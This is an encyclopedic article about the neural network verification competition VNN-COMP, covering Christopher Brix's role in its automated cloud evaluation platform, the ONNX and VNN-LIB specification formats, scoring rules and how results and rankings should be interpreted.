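# Christopher Brix and the shared formats and automated evaluation of the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP)

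## The competition and Christopher Brix's part in it

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a neural network has a stated property or find an input that violates it. Researchers have held it since 2020, alongside the main academic conference on computer-aided verification. Christopher Brix, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, entered his own verifier in 2021 and joined the organisers in 2022. His main contribution is the web platform that installs the competing programs on rented Amazon machines, runs them and returns the logs.

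Neural networks need verifiers because a change to the input that a person might not notice can completely change the output. Such changes can arise by chance or from an attacker. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers responded with dozens of papers a year, many of them proposing a new method together with new benchmarks to test it on. Researchers may well tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with, so the published comparisons were hard to trust, and engineers who wanted to use a verifier had trouble choosing one.

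### What a verifier has to prove

Take a network N that turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output N(x), another list of numbers. A specification consists of a condition φ on the input and a condition ψ on the output. The property holds if

for every x: if x meets φ, then N(x) meets ψ.

The competition poses the question the other way round, a habit it took from research on programs that solve logical formulas:

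is there an x such that x meets φ and N(x) violates ψ?

An x of this kind is a counterexample. If one exists, the correct answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") and the property fails. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. Newcomers tend to find the labels confusing because UNSAT is the desired result.

For example, one of the 2021 benchmarks uses small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose values range from 0 to 1. The network gives each of the ten digits a score and classifies the image as the digit with the highest score. Suppose an image shows a 7 and the network classifies it correctly. The input condition allows each pixel to differ from the original by at most 0.03, and the output condition requires the score for 7 to stay above the other nine. If someone finds an image within those limits that the network classifies as a 1, that image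 is a counterexample and the answer is SAT.

UNSAT is much harder to establish, because the verifier has to rule out every admissible image. There are infinitely many, and even if each pixel could only take the lowest or highest value in its range, there would be 2 to the power of 784. Verifiers therefore work on the whole set at once. They calculate bounds on the values the network can produce, layer by layer, and check whether the 7's lead over each other digit stays above zero. If the bounds are too loose to tell, many verifiers split the problem into smaller ones and try again, a method called branch and bound. According to Brix and colleagues, the top two tools of 2021 and the top three of 2022 all used this method.

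A verifier is sound if it never reports UNSAT when a counterexample exists. Soundness distinguishes proof from thorough testing. Fast attack methods search for counterexamples. Finding one shows that the answer is SAT, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A program that reported UNSAT whenever an attack failed would be unsound, even if it was rarely wrong.

An instance is one network with one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances that are scored together. The digit benchmark combined 15 images, three networks and two sizes of permitted change (0.03 and 0.05) into 90 instances, each with a time limit of two or five minutes.

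### From separate machines to a common test

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University chaired the first edition. In *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, Johnson (2020) invited teams to a "friendly" competition without rankings, meant mainly to share and standardise benchmarks. Eight teams took part. Each reported its own results after running its verifier on its own hardware, which ranged from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory.

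Because of that spread, a reader of the 2020 results could not tell whether a short running time came from a good algorithm or a large server. A verifier that splits a problem into parts can work on many parts at once, so a machine with ten times the processors may solve an instance that a smaller machine could not finish within the time limit. The results were also hard to compare because only one of the eight teams entered all three categories of benchmark.

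The remedy began before Brix had any part in running the competition. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report that they set common file formats for the 2021 edition, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications, and ran all twelve entries themselves on Amazon machines of equal cost. The organisers still had to install each tool by hand, often after a long exchange with its developers about what had gone wrong, and the runs took two weeks.

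### Brix as entrant, organiser and author

Brix and Thomas Noll, also of RWTH Aachen, had themselves entered the competition with Debona, a verifier they built from VeriNet, a tool from Imperial College London. VeriNet bounds each neuron's value between two parallel linear functions of the input, while Debona lets the two slopes differ. This helps with the ReLU, a common building block of networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output never falls below zero, so a flat lower bound at zero can be tighter than a sloping one that falls far below it. Brix and Noll acknowledged in their entry that other researchers had independently published the idea of letting the slopes differ first.

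Debona finished sixth in 2021 with about 202 points, against about 780 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team at several American universities. Part of the gap arose because Debona attempted only four of the eight scored benchmarks, each worth at most 100 points. In 2022 it attempted five of twelve benchmarks and came eighth among eleven entries.

By then Brix was also an organiser, listed on the competition's website (VNN-COMP, 2022) with Bak, Liu, Johnson and another newcomer, Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zurich. The site directed entrants to an "execution framework" on Brix's own web domain, and to benchmarks and results stored under his GitHub account. The report on that edition, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), marks Müller and Brix as equal contributors.

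It is less clear how much of the platform is Brix's own work. Müller and his co-authors credit the automated system to "the organizing team". The individual attribution comes from the VNN-COMP (2025) website, which has the line "Christopher Brix provides the execution framework". The code that automated the 2022 edition is public in a repository on RWTH Aachen's server, with a note that the process was "a bit convoluted and sometimes hectic". Together, these sources make a good case that Brix is the platform's main provider, though not necessarily its only author.

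Brix is the first author of the three-year overview and of the annual reports for 2023 and 2024. The 2024 report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), still links to repositories under his account. More people shared the work in 2025, when Brix was one of four evaluation chairs. Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller of the Technical University of Munich were responsible for the system's front end, and Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen for its back end. The benchmarks and results also moved to the competition's own account. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists Brix fourth among eleven authors.

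Brix's role in 2026 is unclear. That January he helped to organise a teaching session on the competition at an AI conference in Singapore, where Kaulen demonstrated the evaluation system. In March the VNN-COMP website still named Brix as an evaluation chair for the coming edition. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report that followed in November (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), does not list him among its nine authors. It gives special thanks to Volkan Şahin for developing and maintaining the evaluation system, and gives no reason for Brix's absence. The March listing appears to be the last public record of a role for him.

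### Organisers who also compete

Most VNN-COMP organisers also build verifiers and enter them in the competition. In 2021 all three organisers did so. Bak's nnenum came eighth, Johnson's NNV ninth and Liu's NV.jl tenth. In 2022 Müller's MN-BaB came second, nnenum fourth and Debona eighth. In 2026 Bak came second with vibecheck, a verifier that he and a colleague produced over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

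Organisers and entrants overlap partly because the field is small, and the people able to run such a contest are largely those who would want to enter it. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) also invited anyone who wished to help run the competition to write in. Still, organisers who compete have a conflict of interest, because they operate the machines on which their rivals' tools run and decide what happens when the rules are ambiguous.

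In 2023, Brix was running the competition while he belonged to the team behind α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won. In the 2024 report by Brix and colleagues, the team thanks him for work on the verifier during 2023 and 2024, and adds that he did not work directly on any of the competition's benchmarks. However, he co-authored the paper that introduced BICCOS, one of the new techniques in the 2024 entry, which uses subproblems the verifier has already solved to derive extra constraints for the rest. He therefore had a stake in how well the entry did, even if others tuned it.

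There is little reason to think his position explains the victories, though. α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022, before he appeared in connection with the team, and again in 2025 and 2026, when the team's published lists of members and helpers did not include him.

The rules printed in the annual reports set no special terms for organisers' entries, so organisers can compete and take part in decisions that affect their own tools. Such decisions came up in 2021, when third place depended on how the organisers counted start-up time and judged contradictory answers. They awarded third place to two tools. In 2025, a different scoring scheme would have swapped fifth-placed NNV and sixth-placed nnenum, the tools of Johnson and Bak. Kaulen and colleagues disclosed this effect next to the official ranking.

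Openness provides most of the protection that a rule on conflicts of interest might have provided. Every team, including the organisers' own, supplies scripts that install and run its tool, and fixes its settings before the final instances become public. The organisers publish the results and the scripts that compute the scores. For the 2021 competition, Bak and colleagues also released detailed logs and sent each team its results for review, which led to some repeat runs. In 2022 the VNN-COMP website asked readers to "help audit" the figures. Since 2024 the entrants have voted on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, so an organiser cannot simply pick the ones that suit a favoured tool.

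All of this makes it easier to detect an organiser favouring an entry, but doesn't prevent it. Somebody still has to check, and competitors are the most likely to do so. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that the competition version of Marabou, the verifier in third place, was unsound on one benchmark. The optimisation software it relied on could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were to be expected. Haoze Wu, a member of Marabou's team, co-authored that year's report, which includes the finding in a footnote to Marabou's entry.

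## Shared file formats for networks and specifications

Teams can check one another's answers only if their tools work on the same problem, so in 2021 the organisers set two file formats, neither of which Brix invented. Engineers use ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) to move trained networks between machine-learning programs, and VNN-LIB is a text format for verification problems.

### What the two files contain

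An ONNX file stores a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the links between nodes show where each result goes. The file also contains the learned weights, the shapes and number types of the inputs and outputs, and the version of ONNX's operation list that the network uses.

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file contains assertions, which are conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Input names begin with X and output names with Y, and both are numbered from zero. Bak and colleagues state in the 2021 rules that the assertions together describe a counterexample, so the writer of a specification has to describe the unwanted behavior.

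Take a toy network that receives one number x and returns two, x and 1 − x. The property is that the first output stays larger than the second for every x from 0.6 to 0.8. The query looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.6))
(assert (<= X0 0.8))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first two lines give the permitted inputs. The third negates the property by requiring the first output to be less than or equal to the second. The verifier has to decide whether any x satisfies all three lines.

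The first output exceeds the second by x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. As x goes from 0.6 to 0.8, this difference rises from 0.2 to 0.6. It never reaches zero, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. If the first line had 0.4 instead of 0.6, the difference would start at −0.2 and the answer would be SAT. One counterexample would be x = 0.45, for which the network returns 0.45 and 0.55.

Robustness of a classifier needs one more word, "or". In the digit example, the property fails as soon as any one of the nine rival digits catches up with the 7. The counterexample is therefore an image for which the 0 scores at least as high as the 7, or the 1 does, or the 2 does:

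```
(assert (or (>= Y0 Y7) (>= Y1 Y7) ... (>= Y9 Y7)))
```

Writing nine separate assertions instead would require an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as the 7. Such an image may well not exist even if the network is easy to fool. Even a sound verifier would then return UNSAT, and the user would mistake a fragile network for a robust one.

The notation comes from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which are general programs for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes VNN-LIB as a subset of the part of SMT-LIB that covers linear arithmetic on real numbers. For the format, the competition reports cite a 2023 workshop paper by Stefano Demarchi, Dario Guidotti, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella,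 who leads a group at the University of Genoa. The paper presents VNN-LIB and a tool called CoCoNet, and it appeared after the competition had already used the format for two editions.

VNN-LIB is modelled on SMT-LIB, but unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB file leaves out the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deliberate, because it lets a verifier work on the file that engineers deploy rather than a translation of it.

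The separation also makes specifications reusable. ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, has 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and ten specifications. Under one of these, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four specifications apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, so 55 files yield 186 instances.

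### What a common format made possible

Once a team has written code to read the two formats, it can try its tool on every benchmark. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for a counterexample and then tries a few standard bound calculations. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, though it gave 14 incorrect answers. Without common formats, Kaulen would have needed a separate adapter for each benchmark.

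A tool must be able to read a network's file and also support the operations inside the network. In the 2023 edition, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, α,β-CROWN attempted all ten scored benchmarks. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, could attempt only one because its algorithm works on a single type of network.

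Researchers can also write programs that turn old benchmarks into new ones. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The specification needs no change. Their 2026 benchmark drew on four older ones, including ACAS Xu.

Sharing the code that reads the files has gone less well. DNNV, a framework from the University of Virginia, loads networks and properties and simplifies the networks before verification. In 2021 its developers used it in their own entry, DNNF. But VNN-LIB 1.0 came with no standard parser (a program that turns text in a given format into data), and Ladner and colleagues recount that each team wrote its own. These parsers accepted slightly different versions of the language.

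### Benchmarks altered to fit

Benchmark proposers had to express each problem as one network and one list of assertions, and several could do so only by changing the network.

The clearest case is ml4acopf, a benchmark about electrical grids. Its networks predict how to run a grid at low cost, and its specifications limit how far a prediction may violate physical and engineering constraints, such as the balance of power at each node. Calculating these violations requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the proposers built the calculation into the network as a second component. The specification then only has to compare the result with a threshold.

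This moved the difficulty from the specification to the verifier, which now had to handle trigonometric functions inside a network. In 2023, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any of the instances. It solved 19, after its team extended branch and bound to general nonlinear functions that year. By 2026, eight tools solved at least some. The workaround may have helped the field by giving developers a reason to support more than ReLU.

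LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, needed a similar change. Its property compares the network's output with a linear function of the input. The proposers, citing a limitation of VNN-LIB, added a connection that carries the input values to the output, where the specification can refer to them.

The learned database indexes in the nn4sys benchmark were changed more from their original form. A learned index is a set of neural networks that predicts where a database has stored a record. The original design is a tree, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so the proposers merged the networks into one larger network, according to Brix and colleagues. According to the 2026 description, they trained a single larger network instead. The difference matters because a proof about a newly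 trained network does not apply to the tree it replaces.

Some networks were altered because of limits in the verifiers rather than in the format. Two-level lattice networks, which combine many local linear functions, have several parallel paths of computation, but many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, therefore stacked the paths into one fully connected network and filled the missing connections with zeros. Some of these networks have only two inputs but 67 million parameters.

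### Faults of version 1.0

Much of the criticism of VNN-LIB 1.0 has come from its users. Cordeiro's co-authors on the paper include Taylor Johnson, a founding organiser of the competition, and developers of Marabou and of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List.

Their most basic complaint is that nobody had formally defined the language. It had no grammar to determine which files were valid, and no semantics to give each file an exact mathematical meaning. Specialists differ on what version 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, among other things, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor.

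A verifier can lose points by misreading a specification, as seems to have happened in 2023. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, received 35 penalties for incorrect results, and Brix and colleagues attribute all of them, in a footnote to their report, to wrongly parsed constraints in the nn4sys benchmark. However, the report's detailed tables show no penalties for NeuralSAT on nn4sys and all 35 on a benchmark about recognising traffic signs. The footnote probably names the wrong benchmark, since the organisers computed the tables automatically from the result files. The footnote is also the only evidence that parsing was the cause. NeuralSAT scored nothing on traffic signs and finished fourth overall. With the other scores unchanged, 17 correct answers there would have put it third.

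Another complaint is that version 1.0 covers only one network, with one input and one output, while many useful properties compare two runs. To show that a network is monotonic, for instance, a verifier must prove that the larger of two inputs never gives the smaller output. Users worked around the limit by merging copies of a network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can then no longer reuse results about one copy for the other, and that nobody deploys the merged file.

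A version 1.0 file also had no place to state whether the user meant exact real arithmetic or floating-point arithmetic. Computers run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. With the common 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Many verifiers reason as if the network used exact real numbers, so a proof that is correct for the idealised network may be wrong for the program that runs.

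ONNX has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, a central operation in image recognition, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. For other details, it refers readers to the software libraries NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Finally, the files are long. For an image with 784 pixels, the property "no pixel changes by more than 0.03" takes 1,568 separate bounds. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write such a property in a few lines and apply it to a whole set of images. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that automatically translates high-level specifications into VNN-LIB, including some that involve several networks. Automatic translation spares users the risk of negating a property wrongly by hand,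 but it cannot be proved correct while VNN-LIB has no exact meaning.

### What version 2.0 adds

Ann Roy, Allen Antony and Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia and Andrea Gimelli of the University of Genoa published the theory behind VNN-LIB 2.0 in May 2026. They thank Brix and 15 other people for suggestions.

A version 2.0 file begins with its version number, then declares the networks, and only then lists the assertions. Without the version line, the toy query becomes:

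```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The declaration specifies that the network takes one 32-bit floating-point number and returns two. A type checker can now reject a file that refers to a third output, or compares a whole number with a fractional one, before any verifier runs. The names in the declaration need not match those in the ONNX file, so a specification still works after someone re-exports the network with different names.

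A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can also refer to values in a network's hidden layers. If two declarations stand for the same network, the author marks the second as "equal-to" the first. A monotonicity query can therefore declare two copies of a network without merging them into one file, and the verifier looks for a pair of inputs in which the larger one gives the smaller output. The label "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both labels indicate that the verifier may be able to reuse bounds from one network for the other.

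The new standard lets whoever writes a specification choose how its numbers are interpreted. With a type such as float32, the specification concerns the network's actual floating-point behaviour. With the type "real", the writer allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers and accepts that the answer may be unsound for the running program. Many existing verifiers reason this way, and Roy and colleagues considered it undesirable to declare them non-compliant. The "real" type records the assumption of exact arithmetic but doesn't make these verifiers' proofs any safer.

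The harder problem was defining VNN-LIB 2.0 exactly, because it depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition and keeps changing. The standard therefore uses an abstract interface, called a network theory, that lists what a network format must supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each network computes. The definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 is exact relative to what the format supplies. The standard's internal consistency was checked in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

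For real networks, someone therefore still has to write down exactly what each ONNX operation computes. A working group formed in 2024 to do this for a subset of ONNX, but according to Roy and colleagues, it had not announced a release date as of 2026.

Arithmetic in assertions is also limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines of ml4acopf would still have to go inside the network. Assertions still refer to individual numbers, so image specifications stay long, and specifications still have to describe a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself.

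The practical additions may matter sooner than the theory. The standard comes with a shared parser and type checker in C++, which programs in Python and Julia can also use. It defines a common set of commands for running a verifier and checking which features it supports, so a team can adopt version 2.0 without supporting multiple networks straight away.

### Adoption in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition were available in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues write that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. We therefore can't learn much from the main track results about how well a tool supports the new language.

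Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 instances each, had no such fallback. Judging by their names, they cover nonlinear conditions, pairs of networks with the same structure, monotonicity, and networks with several kinds of input.

| Benchmark in version 2.0 only | Tools that solved any instance | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 50 solved (34 UNSAT, 16 SAT) |
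| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 4 | 50 solved (46 UNSAT, 4 SAT) |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 5 | 50 solved (all SAT) |
| Smart-turn multimodal | 2 | 50 solved (all SAT) |

Only six of the 13 competing tools solved anything here: α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, its Python successor n2v, and CORA from the Technical University of Munich. On the last two benchmarks, every solved instance had a counterexample, so no tool demonstrated that it could prove properties of these kinds. The strongest evidence comes from the isomorphic networks benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties. Judging by the benchmark's name, each of these properties involves more than one network.

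David Shriver, one of DNNV's developers, entered a new verifier called Agate that still used a custom parser, which could not yet read strict inequalities. SobolBox, a tool that mainly searches for counterexamples, still accepted only version 1.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027 and to run the tools through its standard commands.

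## Automated evaluation on equal-cost cloud machines

Common file formats let every verifier read the same problems, but a fair comparison also depends on how the organisers install and run the tools. In 2022 a website replaced the manual installation used in 2021, so teams could debug their own submissions without waiting for an organiser to try each fix.

### How a submission runs

A team begins by entering the address of its code's git repository in a web form, along with a commit hash, which identifies an exact version of the code. It can add a script to run after installation, for instance to obtain a licence for commercial optimisation software.

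The website then starts a new cloud machine on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and runs the installation scripts there. If they succeed, the website runs the tool on a preselected set of benchmarks and then shuts the machine down. The team can read all the output live on the site. According to the three-year overview by Brix and colleagues, teams could repeat this as often as they needed, on the same types of machine as in the final evaluation. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which developed the competing verifier MN-BaB, paid for these tests.

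For each instance, the machine calls a preparation script and then a script that runs the tool on the given network, specification and time limit. The tool restarts for each new instance.

According to the VNN-COMP code repository, the website sends commands to the Amazon machines over SSH, a standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely. It keeps track of the running machines and starts new ones when necessary. It also shuts down any machine in its Amazon region that it cannot reach, presumably because a forgotten machine goes on costing money. The instructions therefore warn anyone who runs other machines in that region to label them so that they are not shut down.

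On an empty machine, a tool works only if its scripts install everything it needs, including libraries that have often been on its developer's computer for years. Other researchers can therefore use the same scripts to run the tool and compare their own methods with it.

Automation also shortened the wait for results. According to the VNN-COMP website, submissions in 2025 closed on 14 July, a day late because of problems with the submission system. The organisers presented the results eight days later, on 22 July.

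Even with unlimited testing, a last-minute bug in 2026 made Agate return invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results against it, and it finished with zero points despite 254 correct proofs.

### Equal cost, different machines

The organisers keep the hourly price of the hardware roughly equal across teams and let each team choose its machine. In 2022 the options below cost about three dollars an hour, except for the much weaker t2.large.

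| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor (GPU) | Tools using it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| t2.large | 2 | 8 GB | none | no longer listed |

A GPU performs the same calculation on many numbers at once, while ordinary processors (CPUs) suit work with many different branches. If the organisers had prescribed one machine, they would have favoured verifiers suited to that hardware. Using machines of equal cost avoids this and shows how much a given budget can verify, which users may want to know. But it doesn't isolate the quality of the algorithm, and the amount of CPU power treated as equivalent to a GPU depends on Amazon's prices.

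In 2022, the three tools that ran on the small t2.large machine took the last three places. The hardware is probably not the main reason, since two of them, FastBATLLNN and AVeriNN, attempted only one benchmark each. In 2023, FastBATLLNN ran on the small machine again and solved all 32 instances of the benchmark on two-level lattice networks, the type of network it was designed for. Marabou solved 22 with 64 processors.

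### How the points work

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is SAT or UNSAT. A timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown" earns nothing. The penalty for an incorrect answer was 100 points in 2021 and 2022 and has been 150 since 2023. In 2021 the organisers gave only one point for a counterexample that a simple attack could find, but they dropped this rule the next year.

The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and score the tool as a percentage of the best tool's total, so the best tool gets 100. A negative total counts as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

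The 2023 results for ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, show how this works. It had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, which just fits into the six hours that the rules allow for one benchmark. Brix and colleagues report that nnenum solved all 186 and α,β-CROWN 185, with one incorrect answer:

nnenum: 186 × 10 = 1860 points, or 100%

α,β-CROWN: 185 × 10 − 150 = 1700 points, or 91.4%

If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on that instance, it would have kept 1850 points, or 99.5%. The error put it behind Marabou, which solved four fewer instances but made no mistakes.

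The same error lowers the score more on a small benchmark. On an image-classification benchmark from 2022, which the organisers reran in 2023 without counting it, α,β-CROWN gave 14 correct answers and one wrong one. Its total was 140 − 150 = −10 points, which became a score of zero because scores can't be negative. Further errors would not have lowered it.

The penalty also determines how likely a guess must be to be correct before it raises a tool's expected score. If an answer is correct with probability p and the organisers detect every error, the expected gain is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 150/160, or about 94%. Under the old penalty the threshold was about 91%. A tool that is right 97% of the time therefore gains points on average by answering, even if it has not proved its answers.

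SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs and may report UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, SobolBox received credit for 204 UNSAT answers in the main track and penalties for only two incorrect results of any kind.

Run time affects scores less than it used to. Until 2022, the fastest tool on an instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one. Times under a second counted as one second, and tools within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equally fast. Before applying these rules, the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, because loading a software library and acquiring a GPU can take about five seconds. They estimated start-up time by running the tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. In the three-year overview, Brix and colleagues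 call this measurement flawed and noisy, and note that start-up can take longer than the actual work on easy instances.

Since 2023 there has been no speed bonus, so a verifier's running time doesn't affect its score if it meets the time limit. Start-up time only affects how long a tool may run. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a new tool from the University of New South Wales.

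Two benchmarks in 2026 seem to have exceeded the six-hour limit. Ladner and colleagues repeat the limit, but their statistics show totals of 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf. They don't explain the difference.

### What changed in the verifiers

In 2020 every team used only CPUs. In 2021 three of the top four tools ran on GPU machines, and in 2022 all of the top three did.

GPUs suit branch and bound because splitting produces many similar subproblems, and a GPU can calculate bounds for many of them together. A verifier often splits on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and treats the two cases separately. Each case gives tighter bounds, but ten such splits can produce 1,024 subproblems.

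Tools moved to GPUs less steadily than the early results suggest. In the 2023 report, Brix and colleagues write that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based branch and bound, but Marabou and PyRAT came second and third that year on machines without a GPU. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on machines without a GPU. Tools on GPU machines did not take the first eight places until 2026, and even then the choice of machine is little indication of how a tool verifies networks. NNV, in fifth place, used its GPU only for a statistical method that gives probabilistic guarantees.

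The average number of benchmarks a tool attempted also rose, from 3.0 in 2020 to 5.5 in 2021 and 7.3 in 2022. But the number of benchmarks, including unscored ones, rose from 5 to 9 to 13, so the average tool attempted about 60% of them each year. That share later grew to 86% in 2025, when tools attempted an average of 13.7 of the 16 main-track benchmarks, based on counts from Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 the average was about 17.7 of 24, or 74%, with several new tools competing.

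In 2022, 18 tools registered but only 11 took part. Brix and colleagues suspected that many teams could not take on the work of supporting the formats and so many different benchmarks. Seven teams took part in 2023 and eight in 2024. In 2025, eight submitted and one withdrew during the evaluation.

Participation recovered in 2026, when 11 teams entered 13 tools, with Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University entering two each. Six of the 13 were new: ACT, Agate, SuperSimple, Vanderbilt's n2v, Bright from the University of Kent, and vibecheck from Stony Brook.

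Vibecheck, which Bak and his colleague Doug Wehbe built with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, was by far the most successful newcomer. It combines several known ways of bounding a network's output with a GPU-based branch-and-bound method that its developers describe as "maybe new". In the main track, it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances without penalties, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Bak and Wehbe also entered nnenum, which Bak has submitted since 2020. It came eleventh, with 1,378 solved instances and 58 incorrect results. In two months, two people with an AI assistant had thus come close to matching a verifier that a large team had developed over years. They had the advantage of published methods and many public benchmarks to test against.

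### What a rank measures

Every benchmark counts equally, so the ranking favors tools that score on many benchmarks. In 2026 Bright solved 2,048 instances in the main track, more than NNV (1,991) or CORA (1,776). But it ranked below both because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and scored on 11 benchmarks. A user with a network of that kind might do better with Bright.

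Weighting benchmarks equally also makes an instance in a small benchmark count for much more than one in a large benchmark. In 2026, the safeNLP benchmark for sentence classification had 1,080 instances, almost a third of the main track, while the cersyve benchmark for safety certificates in control systems had 12. If the best tool solves every instance, one from cersyve counts as much as 90 from safeNLP. Without equal weights, though, whoever proposed the most instances would have the most influence on the result.

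Tuning makes the scores harder to apply to other networks. The rules let teams choose settings for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. MN-BaB's developers, for example, selected its verification modes by hand in 2022. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. A user with a new network doesn't have tuned settings for it and usually lacks the developers' knowledge of how to find them. Tuning isn't essential for a high rank, however. NeuralSAT's developers say they do none, and their tool came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

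To limit tuning, the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers in 2021 to supply a program that generates new random instances for the final evaluation, and they made this compulsory in 2022. Teams can still tune for the networks, which usually stay the same, but not for particular images.

Because each instance has its own time limit and a timeout carries no penalty, a competing tool should always keep trying until time runs out. An engineer with thousands of properties to check would often prefer a tool that recognises a hopeless case and moves on. The engineer would also load the network once, while the competition restarts the tool for every property. Brix and colleagues proposed giving tools a whole batch of properties with a shared time limit. Three years later, Ladner and colleagues still list batch processing among their ideas for future editions.

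A rank also doesn't show what the lower-placed tools can do. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on 79 networks as a user would run them, without developers adapting each tool to each benchmark. They found that no single verifier was best on all problems and that leading tools complemented one another. A portfolio, which runs several verifiers or chooses among them, can therefore solve more problems than its best member.

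In the 2023 competition, α,β-CROWN came first on the VGGNet16 benchmark with 15 proofs but found no counterexample, while PyRAT, NeuralSAT and Marabou each found one. The organisers have considered a category for programs that choose among verifiers, but wanted to be sure that such programs would add something, since many entries already combine several strategies.

### Comparing one year with the next

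The winning scores are not a reliable measure of progress between years because they are relative to each year's best tool and benchmarks. If every tool became twice as good, the scores could stay the same.

The organisers carried one benchmark from 2020, on small colour images, through the next two editions as an unscored extra. By 2022 few of its instances remained unsolved, so it could show little further improvement. ACAS Xu has the same problem, since nnenum solved all of it in 2023. New benchmarks have no earlier results to compare against, and rerunning old tools on them doesn't help much, because the developers had tuned those tools for other problems.

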